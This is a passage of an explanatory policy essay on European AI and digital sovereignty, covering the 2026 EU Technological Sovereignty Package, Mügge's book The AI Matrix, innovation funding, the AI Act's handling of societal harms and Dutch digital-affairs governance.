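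Others think independence must come first, because citizens cannot control technology that a foreign government can switch off. Simpson reports in *How a hybrid approach to AI sovereignty is shaping EU digital policy* that a study for the European Parliament concluded that reliance on foreign providers makes the EU "inherently vulnerable to geopolitically driven coercion". Mügge accepts part of this argument. In the March 2025 interview with the University of Amsterdam, he said the EU must invest in its own technology industry so that Europeans develop critical technologies at home.

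But independence does not by itself give citizens control, and it may make control harder to win. One of Mügge's explanations for Europe's strict rules is that it is easier to be tough on foreign companies. If he is right, a successful European AI industry would have more allies in European governments than Google or Meta do, and strict rules would lose support. Citizens would do better to demand rights as a condition of public investment than to wait until the companies are strong. A report co-written by his colleague Leevi Saari for the AI Now Institute warns that public money for AI could mainly benefit the digital giants that already dominate the field.

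Full sovereignty may also be impossible. *Understanding Digital Sovereignty in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes a continuum from self-sufficiency to total dependency and argues that full self-sufficiency is neither feasible nor desirable. Brookings' *Is AI sovereignty possible?* (2026) recommends "managed interdependence" instead. Frederike Kaltheuner and Saari of the AI Now Institute argue that Europe's AI market is so entangled with the dominant American companies that boosting supply and demand cannot separate them.

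This entanglement does little damage to Mügge's proposal, which already relies on foreign suppliers where possible, but it makes independence "where necessary" harder to achieve. A hospital that switches to a European AI model, for example, gains little independence if the model runs on an American cloud. Entanglement is a bigger problem for politicians who promise independence without naming the dependencies they would keep.

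### The 2026 sovereignty package

On 3 June 2026 the Commission presented its European Technological Sovereignty Package. According to AK Europa's *Europe advances digital sovereignty*, it consists of two proposed laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) and the Chips Act 2.0, as well as a strategy for open-source software and a plan for digitalisation and AI in the energy sector. The law firm Vinge sees the package as a shift from regulating digital markets towards building capacity. The package builds on the Commission's competitiveness agenda, which aims to make Europe an "AI Continent" and includes investment in "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI. EU leaders discussed the opportunities and risks of AI in Dublin on 13 November, according to Euronews' *EU-Staats- und Regierungschefs beraten in Dublin über KI-Chancen und Risiken* (2026).

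The assessment below applies Mügge's three trade-offs to these plans, but its conclusions are not his. Much of the evidence comes from the University of Amsterdam's *EU plan for cloud and AI falls short on digital autonomy* (2026), which presents a critique of CADA by five information law researchers.

The package leans heavily towards jurisdictional rather than citizen sovereignty, but CADA may not deliver much of the former. Three American companies control more than 70% of the European cloud market. CADA would create four "Union assurance levels", with increasingly strict requirements for the cloud services that public bodies buy. Only the two highest levels would exclude providers from outside the EU, and the Commission estimates that 10% of uses would need them. Large American providers may be able to meet many of the requirements at the two lower levels.

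Many public services would fall under the lowest level, and the researchers say CADA would limit the extra requirements authorities could set for them. The law would serve neither kind of sovereignty if it even stopped public bodies from deliberately choosing a European alternative, as Kristina Irion, one of the five, warns it could.

The Commission justifies its approach as protection against foreign snooping and a "kill switch", which would let someone abroad turn a service off, and stresses that it does not want to shut out foreign companies. The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, calls this framing pragmatic because it keeps transatlantic tension low (*Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?*, 2026). Küsters, Eckhardt and Kullas argue in *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* that if Europe wins by excluding competitors, it has only postponed its technology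 problems.

Citizens get less attention. The law researchers want more transparency, public participation and local involvement in decisions about cloud and AI projects. Open-source software could give public bodies and users more control, since anyone may inspect and change it. But the researchers find CADA's support for it limited and largely optional.

The EU could want AI sovereignty in order to win the AI race or to leave it. The gigafactories clearly serve the first aim, as does much of CADA, which would create special zones where data centres get permits faster. Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that Europe must establish long-term technological leadership. The law researchers doubt that the Commission has explained why data centres should come before other users of energy, water, land and grid capacity. Mügge asks a similar question about the race as a whole. Silva (2026),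 in *Why ‘Made in Europe’ Won’t Fix AI’s Deeper Problems*, argues that the Commission's drive to put AI everywhere risks serious harm to the environment, public budgets and workers.

Other parts of the package have little to do with winning. Von der Leyen said that Europe could not risk depending on others for the technologies behind its hospitals, energy grids and services, according to ITPro's *The EU is charting a course to digital independence*. A hospital can have a secure cloud service without Europe leading the world in AI. Someone who wants to leave the race could share this defensive aim, and it has no obvious place in Mügge's second trade-off. The top assurance levels serve this aim better than the gigafactories do, especially if foreign companies run the new computing centres or supply what goes into them. The researchers expect non-European providers and developers to keep a strong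 position under CADA.

The package's stated aims are digital independence, autonomy in key technologies, competitiveness and resilience, all for Europe. None concerns the people elsewhere who mine the minerals or clean the data. Moving data centres to Europe would shift some of AI's demand for water and electricity there, so Europeans would bear more of the burden of their own AI use. But more data centres need more chips and metals, and many of those metals come from poorer countries.

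CADA is still a proposal, so Parliament and the Council can change it. The researchers are asking for clear sustainability rules, stronger procurement requirements and more support for European and open alternatives. Parliament's environmental amendments to the AI Act were less demanding than this, and negotiators dropped most of them in the final negotiations.

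## Who gains from AI and which innovation deserves support

Faster permits for data centres have powerful supporters in Europe, while environmental limits on AI have few. *The AI Matrix*, the book Mügge wrote with Regine Paul and Vali Stan, is about such imbalances and has been free to read online since 5 December 2025. Mügge and colleagues treat AI systems as products of conflict and unequal power. In their view, AI's effects on an economy depend on who owns the technology, what the owners want to do with it and who can pay for it.

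### Power in the AI industry

The authors distrust sweeping stories about AI, whether hopeful or gloomy. Forecasts of universal prosperity and of mass unemployment both make AI's effects look the same everywhere and seem to leave governments little to decide. According to the University of Bergen, the authors also think these stories intensify the race between a few superpowers and their technology elites.

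The book begins with the long history of AI and its many forms, then turns to the American industry and its Chinese challenger. The next three chapters cover AI's uneven effects on economic sectors, labour and the rest of the world. The final chapter considers possible futures.

The authors argue that large technology companies use infrastructure and data to cement their dominance. A company with many users learns more about what they want, which helps it improve its product and attract more users. The largest models also need data centres that few companies can afford, so a start-up may have to rent computing power from a competitor. Mügge told the University of Amsterdam that what surprised him most while writing the book was the concentration of power.

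The argument is stronger for infrastructure than for the models themselves. Companies such as China's DeepSeek publish models that anyone can download. A business that has downloaded one no longer needs the developer's permission to run it, but it still needs chips and a data centre.

Mügge and colleagues also argue that competition between the United States and China entrenches dependencies around the world. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* compares AI with earlier technologies that states fought to control, such as naval power, nuclear weapons and space technology. A country caught between the two powers may have to choose one side's technology and accept that side's conditions. Those conditions can change abruptly, as they did with the June 2026 order against Anthropic.

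The paper describes stories about AI as ammunition in political fights over technology and the distribution of wealth. There is good evidence that companies use the race with China this way. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies invoking the race in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings to support policies that include military partnerships and lighter regulation. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, for example, cited the threat of Chinese dominance in an essay opposing AI safety regulation. But a story that helps a lobbyist can still be true, so this evidence is a reason to check claims about the race, not to dismiss them.

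### Workers, older industries and poorer countries

Besides well-paid engineers, AI depends on thousands of poorly paid "click workers", who clean data sets and keep systems running. Mügge thinks the public often overlooks them. In *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence*, the sociologist Antonio Casilli (2025) also counts some of what ordinary users do as labour, including creating content and engaging with advertisements. The two groups need different remedies. Higher wages would help people who label images for a living, but not users who watch advertisements, because they have no employer.

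The book also covers people who must adjust to AI without building it, from established manufacturers in richer countries to farmers in poorer ones. It explains the differences between them by comparing local institutions, ideas, geopolitics and resistance to a prism. Countries face similar pressures from extraction, exploitation and concentration, centred on the United States and China, but these conditions can lead to different results in each place.

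This argument corrects forecasts that treat the world as one labour market, but it is hard to test because the pressure can explain any bad result and a country's institutions can explain any good one. A stronger version would predict which institutions protect workers or small companies, and from what.

The publisher's page for the book carries four endorsements, all favourable, but they are weak evidence of quality because publishers choose them. Cornelia Woll, president of the Hertie School in Berlin, praises the book for challenging the myth that laboratories drive innovation. The sociologist Allison Pugh calls it a "readable takedown of the inevitability of AI" and mentions that it asks whether AI boosts output or just redistributes it. Any answer from 2025 needs regular revision, because the models have improved so much since.

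### Can governments refuse AI?

The book's central political claim is that governments can steer AI and, where appropriate, reject it. Mügge points out that they already steer it through rules, public investment and choices between foreign and domestic models, which he says gives them a responsibility as well as an opportunity.

The claim holds only if AI is divisible, meaning that a government can reject one use and keep another. Mügge says it is, because "AI" covers technologies as different as chatbots, computer vision and smart robots. Governments must also have enough power over the relevant companies or users, and a country that rejects a use of AI must be able to live with the consequences when other countries accept it.

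All of this also applies to some uses of AI within the EU. For example, the AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. European authorities can enforce the ban against local employers and schools, which lose little from it.

Refusing a supplier is harder, but a Dutch case shows that it is possible. Dutch residents use DigiD to log in to government services. The government banned an American takeover of Solvinity, the company behind DigiD, and Solvinity appealed in June 2026, according to NL Times' *Ministry for Digital Economy and Sovereignty*. The government has also decided that only a European company can win the next contract, which starts after August 2028. It will award the contract under a defence and security procurement law that gives it more ways to limit national security risks, as NL Times' *Dutch gov't will only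 allow European company to operate DigiD platform* (2026) explains.

DigiD is a login system, not AI, and it is unusually easy to protect because the state is the customer, can write its conditions into the contract, and has two years to find a replacement. A government that wanted to keep the most advanced American models out of its whole economy would have none of these advantages, and its businesses would lose tools their foreign competitors still had.

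Refusing AI also does not keep out its effects. A Dutch manufacturer still has to compete with foreign factories that use it, and a hospital still has to defend itself against criminals who use it. Poorer countries have even less choice. If foreign buyers use AI to set crop prices, farmers there have to deal with those prices whatever their government decides.

Mügge is right that governments have more choice over how Europeans use AI than talk of inevitability suggests. But they have much less control over how fast the most advanced systems develop and what those systems can do.

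### Which innovation deserves public money?

Governments also steer AI by deciding what to fund. Mügge discussed these funding choices in March 2025 in *AI & Innovation* (Mügge, 2025), responding to the Competitiveness Compass, a Commission strategy that blames Europe's weak productivity on "a lack of innovation". The usual argument is that innovation raises productivity, which brings growth and competitiveness and so makes people better off. Mügge argues that every step in this reasoning is oversimplified.

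Whether innovation raises productivity depends on what kind it is. Mügge's examples of good AI include systems that save energy in factories, help scientists make discoveries or predict extreme weather. He argued that many of these do not need data centres costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT, might transform insurance companies but change many other businesses only modestly, while robots could transform manufacturing. He said that, for productivity, the race between OpenAI and DeepSeek was "a big distraction".

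At the other end, some uses of AI make money but do little good, or do harm. Mügge's main example is advertising. Meta's share price rose when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. Mügge attributed the rise to investors expecting better-targeted advertisements. He also criticised algorithms that squeeze small sellers on Amazon, and AI that removes human contact from work and shopping.

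In Mügge's view, economic growth does not necessarily mean greater welfare, because gross domestic product (GDP) counts good and bad spending alike. If Amsterdam builds so many bicycle paths that people need fewer cars, GDP can fall even though people get around more easily. Germans work on average 25% fewer hours than Americans, but GDP does not count their extra free time.

Another of his examples is less convincing. Americans spent more than $80 billion on diabetes drugs in 2023, about half of it on variants of Ozempic, and Mügge asks whether a healthier society without those costs would be poorer. It would not, but for people who already have diabetes, an effective drug is just the sort of useful innovation he wants. GDP also matters because governments tax it to pay for hospitals and bicycle paths, a point he does not mention.

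Mügge argued that rising tariffs had weakened the idea that a country must produce more cheaply than everyone else to survive. If European cars cost a bit more because the workers earn fair pay, that may be fine. This is easier to accept for cars sold in Europe than for exports, since a foreign buyer has little reason to pay extra for European wages.

Mügge supports some of the Compass's measures, such as targeted research funding and buying European technology, and he agrees with its aim of reducing excessive dependence on other countries. But he objects to treating innovation as good in itself.

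### The case for funding innovation broadly

Economists have a standard argument for supporting research without asking too closely what it is for. An inventor usually captures only part of an invention's value, because others copy it and build on it, so companies left to themselves do too little research. And nobody can reliably predict which research will matter. Companies developed graphics chips largely for video games, for example, and researchers later found that the chips were also very good at training neural networks. An official who sorted technologies by social value in the 1990s might well have judged faster game graphics useless.

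In 2025, Mügge distinguished improved chatbots from AI that helps science. By late 2026, large general-purpose models were doing advanced mathematics and long software projects, and the same model could answer customer complaints and help scientists. The AI race, which he had called a distraction, produced some of the discoveries he wanted. His doubts about AI's benefits to the wider economy have held up better, because a more capable model raises a company's output only after people reorganise their work around it.

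However, a tax credit for all research also pays for research into better-targeted advertisements, which Meta can afford without help. The case for broad funding is strongest in early research, when nobody knows what a discovery will be used for. Mügge's sorting makes more sense once a company wants public money to put a finished product into offices or schools, because officials can then ask what it does and who benefits.

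Mügge argues that governments would not be picking winners if they only supported companies and research areas that promise real value to society. But choosing them for their promise is close to what most people mean by picking winners. The better defence is that public funders cannot avoid such choices. The Dutch Research Council, for example, made one when it funded RegulAite.

Mügge does not say who should decide which innovations deserve support, and his standard, "the social utility of technology", is open to dispute. He sees much advertising as a distraction from the relationships that make people happy, but a baker who finds customers through Instagram might disagree. Scientists can judge whether a weather model works, but a parliament has a better claim to decide whether society needs more advertising, because that is a political question.

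His standard for reducing dependence is easier to apply because it is based on what would happen if a product disappeared. If the game Candy Crush vanished from iPhones, nobody would suffer real harm, and users of X could move to another network. If Microsoft withheld security updates for Teams, thousands of companies would be exposed. The two standards can favour different products. Europe may need a replacement for Teams more urgently than a more capable robot, even though Teams is not an exciting innovation.

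### Individuals and society in the AI Act

Policymakers can favour useful AI through public money or law. In the March 2025 interview, Mügge complained that the AI Act mostly protects individuals and neglects society as a whole. Education and democracy are good test cases for this criticism.

The Act's rules on education support his point. They treat AI as high-risk when schools use it to decide on admissions, grade students or watch for cheating, all of which can wrong a particular student. A chatbot that writes a student's homework is not high-risk under these rules. If a whole generation learned to write less well as a result, the high-risk rules would not address the harm, because no individual decision would have been unfair.

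The Act does more for democracy. Systems meant to influence elections or how people vote count as high-risk. People who use AI to make deepfakes generally have to disclose it. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. It defines systemic risk to include harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights and "society as a whole".

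The Act addresses harms to society, but its tools suit sudden dangers better than slow change. The code of practice that helps developers comply names four risks they must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. Such manipulation could clearly damage democracy. A gradual decline in students' skills, or in the number of companies that control AI, is harder to trace to any single model.

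Other EU laws fill part of the gap. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines, now including ChatGPT, to assess their effects on elections and public debate.

Mügge's related point that the public cannot steer digitalisation is stronger. Under the AI Act, developers assess the risks of their own models and the AI Office checks their work. Individuals can complain to an authority and sometimes demand an explanation of a decision. None of this lets citizens decide whether a technology is used in their schools.

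### A Dutch ministry of digital affairs

Steering also requires someone in government with the authority to do it. In October 2025, the month of a Dutch general election, Mügge and Marleen Stikker, the founder of the Amsterdam technology institute Waag, called for a Dutch ministry of digital affairs. Stikker had already co-signed an opinion piece titled *Nederland ontbeert een minister van digitale zaken* ("The Netherlands lacks a minister of digital affairs") (Stikker, Bogaerts and Wiemers, 2024).

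The software developer Bert Hubert agreed that the existing arrangement was poor. In Computer Weekly's *Dutch voters grasp digital urgency better than their politicians*, he called it absurd that the state secretary for digitalisation, a junior minister, also handled the Dutch Caribbean. But he thought starting with a new ministry was the wrong order, because one would emerge by itself if politicians really cared about the subject.

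The government that took office in February 2026 did part of this by appointing Willemijn Aerdts to a post for the digital economy and sovereignty. She is responsible for AI and algorithms and coordinates digitalisation policy, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Willemijn Aerdts*. Her English title is minister, but in Dutch she is a state secretary at the Ministry of Economic Affairs. The Interior Ministry still handles DigiD and the government cloud planned for state-owned data centres, which was being designed in July, according to NL Times' *Dutch government designing own sovereign data cloud* (2026).

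The new Dutch Digital Service is supposed to make the state less dependent on outside IT suppliers, but it has almost no budget, Monterie (2026) reports in *Zonder budget dreigt Nederlandse Digitale Dienst papieren tijger te worden*. In *Gratis digitale autonomie, zonder digitale dienst*, Hubert (2026) counted at least four times in a few weeks that the government had stated in writing that it had no money for digital autonomy. He also complained that the new cloud services policy consists only of recommendations, which do not apply for another four years, and that it is unclear which of the two ministries involved does what.

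A single ministry could resolve the last of these complaints. It would help less with funding, because the rest of the cabinet would still have to agree to pay.
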